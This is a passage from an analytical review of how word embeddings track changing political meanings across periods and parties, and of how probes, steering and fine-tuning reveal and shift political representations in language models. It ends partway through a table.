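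They applied the model to US Senate speeches from 1858 to 2009, divided into 76 two-year periods. It predicted held-out words better than separately fitted vectors did, though the advantage was tiny with the wider of two context windows (an average log score of −2.204 against −2.212). The neighbours of "values" included "currencies" and "depreciation" in 1858, and "sacred", "principles" and "virtues" by 2000. "Discipline" was first associated with hazing and West Point, and later with deficits and fiscal restraint.

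The vector for "Iraq" moved furthest. Its neighbours were at first other countries and regions, then words such as "invasion" and "troops" around 1980, and "terrorism" and "Saddam" by 2008. Rudolph and Blei point out that the word's definition stayed the same while the subjects discussed with it changed.

The early part of that path is not evidence about the 19th century. Senators didn't mention Iraq in 64 of the 76 slices. Where a word is missing, the model fills in the average of the vectors before and after, so the vectors for a long gap at the start are based on later speeches. The neighbours listed for "Iraq" in 1858 include Yugoslavia, a country that didn't exist until the 20th century.

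Similar caution applies to "prostitution". Senators used the word about once per slice on average, and not at all in two thirds of the slices. Rudolph and Blei interpret its movement from "immoral" and "vile" towards "harassment" and "trafficking" as a change from moral judgement to social concern. They may well be right, but fewer than a hundred mentions is limited evidence for that conclusion.

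### "Equality" in 161 years of news

Political scientists often have much less text than this. In *A Timely Intervention*, Rodman studied 3,105 news items from 1855 to 2016 with "equality" in the headline. They contain about 206,000 words, and the earliest of her seven periods has only 80 items.

To build Rodman's benchmark, two coders sorted the same 400 items by whose equality was at stake, agreeing 89% of the time. A statistical model then used their labels to estimate each topic's share of the items in the six later periods. The model was unstable for the earliest period, so the benchmark for that period comes from hand coding all 80 of its items. Rodman then took five topics that a single word could stand for, such as "gender" and "treaty", and compared each topic's share with the cosine similarity between that word and "equality". She had already merged synonyms such as "Negro", "freedmen"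 and "African American" into one term, because otherwise a change of vocabulary would have looked like a change in the concept.

| Method | Treatment of time | Correlation with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Fits each period separately | 0.554 |
| Overlapping | Adds some text from the adjacent periods | 0.563 |
| Chronological | Starts each period from the previous period's vectors | 0.611 |
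| Aligned | Fits each period separately, then applies Procrustes | 0.514 |

The chronological method performed best, and the other three were statistically indistinguishable. Rodman measured the cosine similarity between two words within the same period. Rotating the vector space doesn't change that similarity, so it can be compared across periods without alignment, although Rodman treats misaligned spaces as an obstacle. The aligned method should give the same results as the naive one apart from random variation, so its poor performance is not evidence about how well Procrustes alignment works. Alignment matters when a researcher compares a word's vector with the same word's vector from an earlier period.

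Even the best correlation, 0.611, leaves more than half of the variation in the benchmark unexplained. The benchmark also assumes, as Rodman states, that if more articles about equality concern women, "equality" and "gender" have become closer in meaning. Her study therefore mainly tests whether word vectors can recover the topics people discussed in connection with equality.

Between the world wars, American news used "equality" largely about nations, and one of the word's most vocal users was Adolf Hitler, who announced in 1937 that Germany had won its "battle for equality". The vectors show "social" close to "equality" after the Civil War, when "social equality" was a euphemism for contact between Black and white Americans. The similarity between the two words fell before the civil rights era and rose again in recent decades. The vectors didn't explain the rise, so Rodman went back to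 the articles and found that "social equality" had expanded to cover economic relationships and access to elite institutions.

### Party names in the Greek parliament

If a party changes, the words used around its name might change too. Dritsa, Thoma and colleagues (2022), in *A Greek Parliament Proceedings Dataset for Computational Linguistics and Political Analysis*, looked for such changes in 1.28 million speeches from 1989 to 2020. They replaced all references to each party with a single symbol, so that abbreviations and grammatical endings wouldn't make one party's name count as several words.

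Before choosing a method, the researchers ran each candidate ten times with different random starting numbers and checked whether it picked out the same changed words each time. Procrustes was among the less stable methods. The most stable method compared lists of neighbours, but it mostly found ordinary verbs, which shows that a method can be consistent without finding anything of political interest. They chose Compass, which fits each period's vectors against a fixed set trained without regard to date.

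The word vectors for the names of New Democracy (centre-right), PASOK (centre-left) and the Communist Party stayed very similar from each parliamentary period to the next. Drops in similarity often coincided with organisational changes in the parties. The vector for PASOK shifted when the party became the main component of a new party, KINAL. The vector for New Democracy moved from near "opposition" to near "coalition government".

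A stable vector for a party's name doesn't establish that the party kept its positions, since many of the words around the name in parliament are the names of leaders, rivals and partners. SYRIZA, for example, grew from a loose left-wing coalition into the largest party and led the government from 2015. Dritsa and colleagues suggest that the high similarity between its name's vectors over these years may reflect a consistent message against austerity, but the SYRIZA government accepted a new bailout with austerity conditions in 2015.

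### Rare words and party differences

None of these methods handles a word well if it occurs only a handful of times. Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart (2023), in *Embedding Regression*, get around this by borrowing. They take existing vectors, trained on a huge collection such as Wikipedia, and build a new vector for each use of a word from the words around it:

v = A·u

Here u is the average of the surrounding words' vectors. The matrix A, estimated once from a large collection of text, reduces the influence of common words. Applying A changed the nearest neighbours of "Trump" in the *New York Times* from words like "but" and "that" to words like "president" and "impeaching".

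Since every use has its own vector, those vectors can be the outcome in a regression, with the speaker's party as the explanation:

v = β₀ + β₁·Republican + error

If Democrats' uses of "trade" average (0.2, 0.9) and Republicans' average (0.8, 0.5), then β₀ is (0.2, 0.9) and β₁ is (0.6, −0.4). The length of β₁, about 0.72, measures how differently the parties use the word. To test whether chance could produce a gap this large, the method shuffles the data 100 times so that vectors and parties no longer match, and counts how often the shuffled gap is larger than the real one.

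Rodriguez and colleagues reran Rodman's comparison this way. Their method tracked the benchmark about as well as her chronological one and took milliseconds instead of about five hours. It also gave more sensible neighbours. In Rodman's model, the neighbours of "german" for 1855–1879 included "hitler", though Hitler was born in 1889, probably because her first period starts from vectors trained on all 161 years. As with Yugoslavia in the Senate speeches, sharing information between periods had carried later history into an earlier one.

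In congressional speeches from the Obama years, Democrats and Republicans differed more in their use of "immigration" than in their use of "abortion" or "marriage". The neighbours of "immigration" included "reform" and "overhaul" for Democrats, and "enforce" and "laws" for Republicans. Men and women in the same party used all three words more similarly than members of the same sex in different parties did. When Rodriguez and colleagues replaced party with the first NOMINATE dimension, "immigration" moved steadily closer to "enforce" as speakers' scores became more conservative.

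The parties also differed by a statistically significant amount in their use of "and", "but" and "also". With this much text, even small differences can be significant, so it is more informative to compare the size of a gap with the gap for such filler words. The result also doesn't show that the two parties define immigration differently, since they may agree on what it is and disagree about what to do. Rodriguez and colleagues say they use "meaning" to refer only to the distribution of nearby words.

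Sometimes that distribution does reveal a new referent. Until about 1950, British and American legislators both used "empire" mainly in connection with the old European powers. Their usage then diverged abruptly, as members of Parliament went on discussing the British empire while members of Congress increasingly meant the Soviet Union's ambitions.

A party realignment is harder to detect. Suppose the two parties exchange positions on trade and each starts giving the other's old speeches, word for word. If both parties speak equally often, the text as a whole is the same as before, so a vector fitted to all of it would not change. The length of β₁ would also stay at 0.72, but its direction would reverse, from (0.6, −0.4) to (−0.6, 0.4). A researcher therefore has to compare the direction of the gap across periods, as well as its size, to detect a swap.

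### How much of the movement is noise?

Any two samples of text give slightly different word vectors, even if no meanings have changed. The differences are largest for rare words, because a few unusual sentences can move their vectors a long way. Some Greek parliamentary periods lasted only one to seven months, and Dritsa and colleagues merged these with the periods that followed because large shifts in so little text usually came from the lack of data. Their comparison of the decades before and during the financial crisis shows the effect of sparse data on the word "haircut". During the crisis, its neighbours included "repurchase" and "reduction", which fit its new sense of a cut in debt. Before the crisis, they included "sixteen-year-old" and "empirical", which don't fit any particular sense of the word.

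In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) measured this noise by shuffling English fiction from 1900 to 1999 between decades, so that each "decade" contained an even mixture of text from the whole century. No word's meaning could really change between these shuffled decades, so any remaining movement in the word vectors had to come from sampling and from the method itself.

The claims they tested included two "laws" proposed by Hamilton and colleagues: frequent words change more slowly, and words with many senses change faster. The correlation between a word's frequency and its measured change was −0.748 in the real text and −0.747 in the shuffled text. Frequency and number of senses together explained 68% of the variance in the real data and 60% in the shuffled data, so at most a small part of the apparent pattern reflected history. Words still moved more on average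 in the real text than in the shuffled text, as they should if the method picks up some real change.

Hamilton and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem. For this analysis they avoided one common type of embedding because it makes frequent words look stable. They instead used word2vec, starting each decade's training from the previous decade's vectors. Dubossarsky and colleagues relied mainly on the type that Hamilton's group had avoided, although they report similar results for word2vec in a control that used text from a single year. *Word Embeddings* (2020) later found that, for the law about frequency, averaging over several aligned runs clearly separates real text from shuffled text. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) had called the question open, and it is probably safest to treat it as open still. For political work, the comparison with shuffled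 text matters more than the laws do, because a word that suddenly becomes rare or common may appear to change in meaning for that reason alone.

Shuffling doesn't help with changes of topic, because these are real changes in the text. In Hamilton's results, the word "male" moved because discussions of gender equality became more common, while its definition stayed the same. Lange, Benner and colleagues (2025) use the example of "Ukraine" in the German parliament in *ttta*, a software package that still offers Hamilton's method. Between 2004 and 2024, the word moved from near Russia and China towards Europe, and then towards war. Whether to call this a change of meaning depends on the purpose. A dictionary editor would ignore it, but someone who wants to know what a speech signals about its speaker probably shouldn't, because taking a position on Ukraine commits a politician to different things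 once there is a war.

### One vector for each use of a word

Word2vec gives "red" a single vector per period, whether the text concerns revolution or a warning light. BERT, a language model from 2018, computes a new vector each time a word occurs, based on the sentence around it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Semantic Consistency*, compared the two on articles from the Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* from 2004 to 2023. They trained a separate word2vec model for each year and aligned the models with each other. They used one fixed BERT model for all years and averaged its vectors for each keyword within each year.

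| Similarity of a word's first and last vectors | Over 3 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.790 | 0.746 |
| BERT | 0.993 | 0.985 |

The word2vec row suggests that much of the movement in its vectors is not real change in meaning. Real change should be far larger over twenty years than over three, yet nearly all of the movement appears within three. BERT's vectors are much steadier, and they can separate senses of a word within a single year. For example, its vectors for "red" in a phrase about the army's revolutionary heritage and in one about a power-grid warning had a similarity of 0.68.

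But BERT's steadiness doesn't show that it is accurate, because the study has no list of known changes, like Hamilton's 28, to test whether BERT's vectors change when a word's meaning does. Cosine similarities from two different kinds of model also aren't directly comparable. And one fixed model will tend to give the same word similar vectors in any year, because what it learned in training stays the same. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could hide gradual changes in meaning, especially over 30 years or more.

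The gain from contextual vectors also depends on the task. Rodriguez and colleagues' much simpler approach did about as well as RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, at telling "Trump" the person from "trump" the verb or noun. The clearest advantage of contextual vectors is that a researcher can group individual uses of a word by sense and count how common each sense is in each period, instead of tracking only the word's average vector.

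### What carries over to language models

Large language models learn from the same kind of evidence as word2vec, which words occur near which others, so they should pick up the same political associations, including "equality" with treaties in some texts and with marriage in others. Hamilton's method produces separate vectors for "equality" in the 1930s and the 1990s, and a researcher can measure the distance between them. A language model has one set of weights fitted to text from all periods together, so it has no 1930s vector to retrieve. Any difference between periods has to come from the context the model is given, as it did when BERT processed newspapers from different years.

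A probe's weights refer to the coordinates of one particular model. If a developer trains a new model from scratch, its coordinates needn't match the old ones, just as word vectors from two different decades needn't match, so there is no reason to expect the old probe to work. But a model's coordinates don't change while the model stays fixed. If a probe fitted in 2023 fails on speeches from 2026 in the same model, the cause must be the new text or a change in what its labels mean, not a rotation of the coordinates.

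The shuffling control is easy to apply to political probes. Anyone who reports that a probe gets worse with time can shuffle the dates of the test speeches and repeat the measurement. The trend should then disappear, and if it doesn't, time wasn't the cause.

Language models may also have the problem seen with "hitler" and "yugoslavia". In both studies, each period had its own vectors, but later events still affected the earlier vectors through the parts that the periods shared. In a language model, the periods share all the weights, so a model asked what a liberal believed in 1935 could easily mix in associations from later decades. None of these embedding studies tested that, and their results can't show how large the effect would be.

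## How does a model represent political sides?

To find a political side in a language model, researchers look for a combination of activations that tracks party or ideology across many different texts. Kim and colleagues used prompts that name a politician, and Tam used politicians' tweets. Simple linear probes worked well in both cases, but it is less clear what they measure.

### Ordering the members of one Congress

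Kim and colleagues wrote one prompt for each of their 552 politicians from the 116th Congress and gave the prompts to the models Llama-2, Mistral and Vicuna. Each prompt asked for a statement by the politician and supplied the first words of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers recorded each model's activations at this point, before it had written any of the statement.

They fitted their probes to attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier words to the current one. Llama-2 has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it needed 1,024 probes. Each probe used ridge regression, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

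Σ(y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

Here x is the head's activation, y is the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, and the sum runs over politicians. The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with 128 weights trained on only 276 politicians would fit chance patterns in the sample. The other 276 politicians served as the test set, and then the two halves swapped roles.

Rank correlation measured how well the probe ordered the politicians, with 1 meaning exactly the right order and 0 meaning an order unrelated to the right one. The best head reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlation slightly, to between 0.864 and 0.885.

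A large part of such a figure can come from party alone. Take a Congress split evenly between two parties whose scores don't overlap, and a probe that separates the parties perfectly. If r is the rank correlation inside each party, the overall figure is

0.75 + 0.25 × r

A probe that used only each politician's party, and ordered the members of each party at random, would score 0.75. An overall score of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.4 within each party, so the probes probably capture some differences within the parties, but much less than 0.85 suggests. This matters for realignment because a direction that mostly represents party membership could stay accurate while the parties' positions change.

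Kim and colleagues also tested whether the relationship is linear. Small neural networks, which can fit curves, did no better overall than the linear probes (0.855, 0.838 and 0.872). When the researchers replaced each score y with sin(10y), which scrambles the left–right order, linear probes on the best heads reached only about 0.55. With randomly shuffled scores, the best heads still reached about 0.15, probably because the best of 1,024 attempts usually scores above zero by chance.

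All the labels come from a single Congress, so the fit can't show whether the same weights would work for a later one. Every prompt also contains the year 2019, which can't help a probe tell politicians apart but may affect all the activations. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment for the 106th to 108th Congresses, changing the year in the prompt to 1999, 2001 or 2003. The best heads reached between 0.798 and 0.874. This shows that the models hold information about those Congresses too, but Nourji fitted new probes each time, so it doesn't show whether weights fitted to one Congress would work for another.

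### Names or politics?

A prompt with little except a politician's name may test only what the model has memorised about that person. Kim and colleagues note that the models may have memorised the DW-NOMINATE scores themselves, which are probably in the training text.

Nourji tested how much of the ideology signal comes from the name alone by asking models to spell each name backwards. This task has nothing to do with politics, but probes fitted to the resulting activations still predicted ideology fairly well. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each model.

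| Prompt | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a member of the 116th Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Same politicians, name spelled backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The figures for backwards spelling are close to or below 0.75, so the models may have recalled little more than each politician's party. Asking for a political statement strengthens the signal somewhat, but most of it is present without that request.

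Two further tests by Kim and colleagues make pure memorisation of the scores unlikely. In the first, they applied the probes fitted to politicians, without refitting, to prompts about 400 news outlets. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced groups of analysts rate individual articles. No outlet has a DW-NOMINATE score, so the model can't have memorised one. But outlets also have reputations, and the name "Fox News" may produce activations like those for a Republican politician because the training text so often mentions Fox News and Republicans together.

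In the second test, which involved no names, the models wrote essays on subjects such as abortion, and the researchers computed the probe's score at each word. Passages on a woman's right to decide about her own body scored as liberal, and passages that described abortion as ending a human life scored as conservative. This is better evidence that the direction relates to political content, but it consists of selected examples, with no overall accuracy figure.

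Tam's experiment measures the same thing on a much larger scale. Each input was one tweet without its author's name, and a separate probe for each layer predicted the author's party. In the first five layers, AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70, so these layers held little usable information about party. AUC passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. At layer 18, the probe's AUC was 0.945, or 0.935 when Tam tested it on tweets that were not used to fit it.

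Tweets can still reveal who wrote them, because a few hundred politicians wrote all 190,491 and many have favourite phrases. If the fitting and test sets both included tweets by the same person, part of the AUC would come from recognising individuals. A stricter test would use only tweets by politicians who are not in the fitting set.

Tam also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a list of at most 64 active "features" from a dictionary of 32,768. One of the features most useful for predicting party responded to attacks on the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy. The 30 tweets that activated it most strongly all leaned Republican. A feature like this may partly represent opposition to whoever is in office, so its link with one party could weaken or reverse when a different party takes the White House.

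### Why the two AUC figures differ

Tam also tried a simpler way to find a direction at layer 18, by subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one. This difference of means gave an AUC of only 0.715. Tam concludes that the model's representation of party is "multi-dimensional", because the line between the two averages doesn't capture it.

The gap alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the probe's weights also form a single direction, and scores along it reach 0.945. The right single dimension is therefore enough to separate the parties well.

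The two methods differ in how they treat variation that has nothing to do with party. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and Republican tweets average 1 higher on both. The first number also depends heavily on the tweet's topic, so within each party it varies with a standard deviation of 3. The second has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two numbers vary independently and follow normal curves:

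| Direction | Gap between parties | Spread within each party | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (1, 1) | 2 | 3.04 | 0.68 |
| Second number only, (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

The difference of means gives both numbers equal weight, so it takes in all the noise from the topic. A probe learns from the labelled tweets to ignore the first number almost entirely. In general, if both parties' activations have the same normal spread, the best direction is

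w = Σ⁻¹(μ_R − μ_D)

where μ_R and μ_D are the two averages and Σ describes how activations vary within a party. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of noisy directions. The figures of 0.715 and 0.945 therefore imply that the line between the averages contains a lot of variation unrelated to party. They don't show how many separate political directions the model has. A direct way to look for more would be to remove the first direction from the activations and fit another probe to what is left. If the second probe also predicted party well, the information would occupy more than one dimension.

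The gap between the difference of means and the probe also varies from model to model. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on statements they had labelled as left- or right-leaning. For Llama3-8B, the difference of means classified 92% correctly and the probe 96%. For Gemma-1B, the figures were 64% and 92%. Their difference-of-means method used a fixed threshold of zero, so some of its errors may come from the threshold instead of the direction.

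The best direction for prediction may not be the best one for steering. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) chose the difference of means for steering, partly because earlier work had found it more effective. Steering with it shifted models' answers to a political questionnaire in several languages, including Turkish and Slovenian.

### What changes when researchers push

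A probe can make good predictions from information in the activations even if the model doesn't use that information. Kim and colleagues tested whether the models used it by adding the probes' weights to the activations while the models wrote essays about nine issues. They varied how strongly they added the weights and how many attention heads they changed, which produced 1,134 essays across the three models. GPT-4o then rated each essay from liberal to conservative. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average ratings of ten people, some from each party and some from neither.

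The correlation between the push and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and less well on free speech and trust in science. Stronger pushes did not help, because fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent beyond the range used. Even within that range, an essay could mix both sides. When pushed to the right on same-sex marriage, Llama-2 wrote that people should be able to marry someone of either sex, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

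In Llama-2, steering only the layers before layer 22 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering only the later layers had no effect (−0.022). Yet one of the model's ten attention heads that best predict ideology is in layer 26. So a probe can predict ideology well from activations that have little influence on what the model writes.

Tam steered at layer 18 because the later layers could still act on the change. Across 150 prompts, the outputs often reversed their stance, as in the Medicare example, or switched to the other side's vocabulary. They also quoted real politicians and experts, but Tam couldn't find a source for the quotations. Answers to prompts with no explicit political content sometimes changed too. When asked where in the US to move, the model suggested Portland and Seattle after being steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha after being steered right. Its advice on which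 car to buy showed no political shift.

Some of Tam's examples don't fit the labels. For "Repealing Obamacare would", the model produced text opposing repeal whether it was pushed left or right. For "Packing the Supreme Court would be", pushing the model left produced a quotation in which Barack Obama condemned the idea as a threat to democracy, which is not the more common position among Democrats. Pushing it right produced an attack on Donald Trump and then a defence of adding seats, with neither a Republican speaker nor the usual Republican position. These mismatches may occur because Tam's labels record who wrote each tweet, not which policy it supports.

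### What remained after ablation

Tam also tried removing the partisan direction instead of adding to it, which researchers call ablation:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. With the weights (0.5, −1) from the earlier example, ablation turns the Democratic tweet's activation (1, 2) into (1.6, 0.8). The weighted sum is now 0.5 × 1.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0. Ablation makes this sum 0 for every activation, so the probe can no longer distinguish any two tweets at that layer.

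Even with the direction removed, the model could still lean to one side. It described Bernie Sanders neutrally, but it called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and predicted that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam offers three explanations, which could all be true: the model may have a general leftward lean spread throughout its weights, party may be represented in more dimensions than the one removed, and later layers may rebuild the signal from other information.

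A general leftward lean doesn't explain the Medicare answer, which leans right. The mix of left-leaning and right-leaning answers fits better with the second explanation, in which opinions on particular issues are partly separate from the overall direction. A simpler possibility is that setting the partisan component to zero doesn't make the model neutral. It would do so only if zero lay midway between the parties, which the method doesn't guarantee. There are too few published examples to choose between these explanations.

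Alignment training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is one possible source of a general lean. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after this stage, using Tam's direction and 84 prompts on subjects from abortion to cooking a steak. It concludes that alignment training leaves the model's partisan structure intact. Using one direction for both versions is reasonable because the assistant was trained starting from the text predictor's weights, so their coordinates should largely match.

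### One axis or several?

A single left–right axis describes many parties poorly. Hu and colleagues cite France's National Front, which people usually call far right although it has supported left-leaning economic policies. Political scientists therefore often place European parties on two axes, one for economics and one for culture. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses these two axes to compare models with parties. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) fits a separate probe for each party instead of using shared axes.

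Hu and colleagues looked for four dimensions inside eight models:

| Dimension | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Equality | Market |
| Diplomatic | Globe | Nation |
| Civil | Liberty | Authority |
| Society | Progress | Tradition |

Hu and colleagues took 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement about each one, following set definitions. They then computed a vector for each concept at each layer. At layer 8 of Llama3-8B, the vectors for "equality" and "authority" had a cosine similarity of 0.85, even though equality is a concept from the left and authority is one from the right. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17. They conclude that the model mixes these concepts together in earlier layers and separates them in later ones.

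The figure of 0.85 may have little to do with politics. It comes from a method that finds the direction in which pairs of statements differ most, whatever the reason. In an early layer, that could be length or wording. The method was also the least accurate of the three tested. The low similarity at layer 28 is more informative because political differences are much clearer in the activations there.

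Hu and colleagues also compared their four probes with a single left–right probe. The single probe also did well on statements like those used for fitting, but its accuracy dropped on statements from other sources, while the four probes stayed accurate. This suggests that the finer distinctions are useful. However, some of the new statements came from the same political quiz that had supplied the definitions of the four dimensions, so the test favoured the four probes.

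In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) found that steering along a direction can affect one task and not another. Zhang steered models with probes fitted to DW-NOMINATE scores, as Kim and colleagues had, and asked the models whether political statements were biased. When steered left, Llama-2 called more statements conservative, as if judging them from its new position. Llama-3.1 mostly did the opposite and called more statements liberal. Steering had less effect when the model simulated a vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump, which Zhang attributes to multiple, partly separate representations of ideology. But the voting prompts also told the model to answer as a liberal or a conservative, and that instruction may have outweighed the steering.

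Nourji also tested politicians outside the United States, probing for the left–right scores of 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The rank correlations were far lower than for Congress (see the table above). European politicians probably appear less often in English text, and their left–right divide may not match the American one. The age of the data isn't the main reason for the gap, since the US Congresses from the same years gave high correlations.

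The attention heads that best predicted ideology in Congress also tended to be the best at predicting it in the European Parliament, with a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92 between the two rankings. Nourji interprets this as a partly shared structure. The correlation is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because each head outputs 128 numbers, and the direction that predicts American ideology could be at right angles to the one that predicts European ideology in the same head.

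Kim and colleagues tested the congressional probes' weights by applying them to 411 parties outside the US. The overall rank correlation was 0.531. It was above 0.9 in Australia and New Zealand and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some countries. The American direction therefore seems to work in some English-speaking democracies but fail in some other countries.

These results fit a model with several overlapping political directions. If the cosine similarity between an economic and a cultural direction is 0.5, moving an activation by 1 along the economic direction also moves it by 0.5 along the cultural one. Like DW-NOMINATE, a single left–right probe would work well only where people's economic and cultural views are correlated.

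### Positions stored as packages

If political directions overlap, teaching a model one opinion should change others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 (training it further) on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose. One version of the answers favoured free markets, and another favoured left-leaning policies. None of the examples mentioned parties or politicians.

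The researchers then asked about other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and medicine, and had another copy of GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 1 for political lean. Across these subjects, training on right-leaning economics moved the average score 0.186 to the right, and training on left-leaning economics moved it 0.168 to the left. Even preferences about food and holidays shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Three other models, two from other developers, scored the answers in nearly the same pattern.

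The effect also occurs when the training subject isn't openly ideological. Training on 50 workplace questions, on topics such as hiring and performance reviews, with answers that stressed systemic causes moved the model left by 0.152. Putting five of the right-leaning economics answers in GPT-4.1's prompt had little effect on its answers about most other subjects, so the extra training did more than supply examples of a viewpoint.

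These results suggest that the model stores political positions in groups. In the training text, people who favour low taxes also tend to share views on policing and the environment. When fine-tuning rewards one of these views, the easiest adjustment may be one that also shifts the model towards the others. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on one political topic shifts a model's stance on others, and they look for the cause in individual neurons (*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*).

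The packages don't simply match "left" and "right", however. A model trained to prefer classical music, in the voice of a snobbish professor, gave a hostile answer about transgender people but moved left on the environment. Graham and colleagues suggest that models adopt specific personas that fit the data, but say they don't yet know the mechanism. The model trained on right-leaning economics also gave more extreme answers to prompts that invited hard-left views, where its score rose from 0.11 to 0.31. Part of the change may therefore come from weaker restraint rather than a shift in political position.

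The effect was also much smaller in Gemma-3, an open model, where the shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When the researchers mixed the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the rightward shift remained significant in only two of ten subject areas, though the leftward shift remained in all ten. The study measured only what the models wrote, so "stored as packages" is an inference about their activations.

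If the inference is right, packages matter when a single position changes sides. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on answers that favour free trade, a view that has moved from Republicans towards Democrats since the Bush years. The mix of old and new text in the model's training would determine which other opinions it adopted along with free trade, and those opinions could belong to the wrong party. Graham and colleagues didn't test a position that had changed sides.

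### Knowing the order but not the level

A model may correctly identify which of two parties emphasizes an issue more without correctly estimating how much either emphasizes it. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested seven models on eight parties in Japan and South Korea. They tested emphasis, the share of its manifesto that a party devotes to an issue, rather than the party's position on the issue. The correct answers came from the Manifesto Project, whose coders assign each segment of a manifesto to a policy category.

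The models were asked which of a country's four main parties emphasised an issue most and which least. In separate prompts, the models rated one party's emphasis on an issue on a four-level scale from "not really addressed" to "a core priority". Attia and Chudziak compared the results with the best score a model could get by always giving the same answer.

| Task | Models correct | Best constant answer |
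|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Give one party's exact level | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Come within one level | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The models ordered parties well, but they placed them less accurately than a constant answer would have. Most of the errors overstated how much priority a party gave an issue. Models called an issue a moderate or core priority 72.2% of the time, when the true figure was 33.7%. Because they overstated priority fairly consistently, ordering the parties by these ratings still worked about as well as asking the models for the order directly.

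Attia and Chudziak suggest that text often compares parties but rarely states what share of a manifesto concerns welfare, so a model can learn the order without the quantities. Alternatively, the models and the coders may use the scale differently. Under the coding, an issue is a core priority if it takes up more than 10% of a manifesto, but an ordinary reader might use the phrase for an issue that takes up much less. When the prompt supplied the correct levels, accuracy rose to 95.6%, but this mainly shows that the models could copy an answer. Attia and Chudziak accept that this result doesn't rule out a problem with the scale.

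Probes can have a similar weakness, because rank correlation, like AUC, doesn't change if all of a probe's scores rise by the same amount. Kim and colleagues' probes got the levels roughly right for the politicians they were fitted to, explaining about 82% of the variance in held-out scores. When the three models wrote essays without steering, the average probe score was slightly conservative for each model. But when they wrote short statements on the same nine issues, also without steering, GPT-4o rated the average statement as liberal.

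## Can one model hold the meanings of several periods and sides?

A model with a 2023 cutoff is trained on text from years when praise for free trade came mainly from Republicans, and from later years when it came more often from Democrats. The model could average usage across all this text, which would leave free trade weakly linked to whichever party praised it more overall. Or it could store both usages and select between them using clues in the prompt, such as a date or a speaker's name.

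One formula covers both possibilities:

P(party | text, context) = Σ P(period | context) × P(party | text, period)

The sum runs over periods. The first factor is the weight that the context gives to a period, and the second is how strongly the text pointed to a party at that time. Suppose 60% of the training text about trade comes from an earlier period, when Republicans wrote 70% of the praise for trade, and 40% comes from a later period, when they wrote 40% of the praise. If the model only averages over the periods, the chance that a speech in favour of trade is Republican is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58, whatever year the prompt mentions. If the model selects the right period perfectly, the chance is 0.70 for the earlier period and 0.40 for the later one.

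A model that only partly selects the right period can still favor the wrong side. If a mention of 2022 raises the later period's weight only from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of a Republican answer is 0.52, so the model still leans Republican. Without any clue to the period, averaging and selection both give 0.58, so only a test that varies the context can distinguish them.

Training puts some pressure on a model to select the meaning that fits the writer and the period, because clues about both make the next word easier to predict. But ordinary text seldom includes the year it was written. Names, topics and style are much more common clues, so a model may respond to them more strongly than to a date in the prompt.

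### One model, two sides

The clearest evidence of selection concerns political sides. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or as a conservative Republican. They compared these personas with an empty instruction and an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

They put 9,493 common words into five short prompts each, such as a request to define the word. They recorded the activation at the end of each prompt, at layer 24 of 32, and averaged the five. They also built 33 "semantic axes", such as good–bad, soft–hard and liberal–conservative, from ten pairs of opposite words each:

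axis = average of [h(positive word) − h(negative word)]

Each persona has its own set of axes and word activations. A word's position on an axis is the cosine similarity between the word's activation and the axis. If words near the "liberal" end of one axis also tend to fall near the "good" end of another, positions on the two axes correlate.

| Instruction | Correlation between "liberal" and "good" |
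|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
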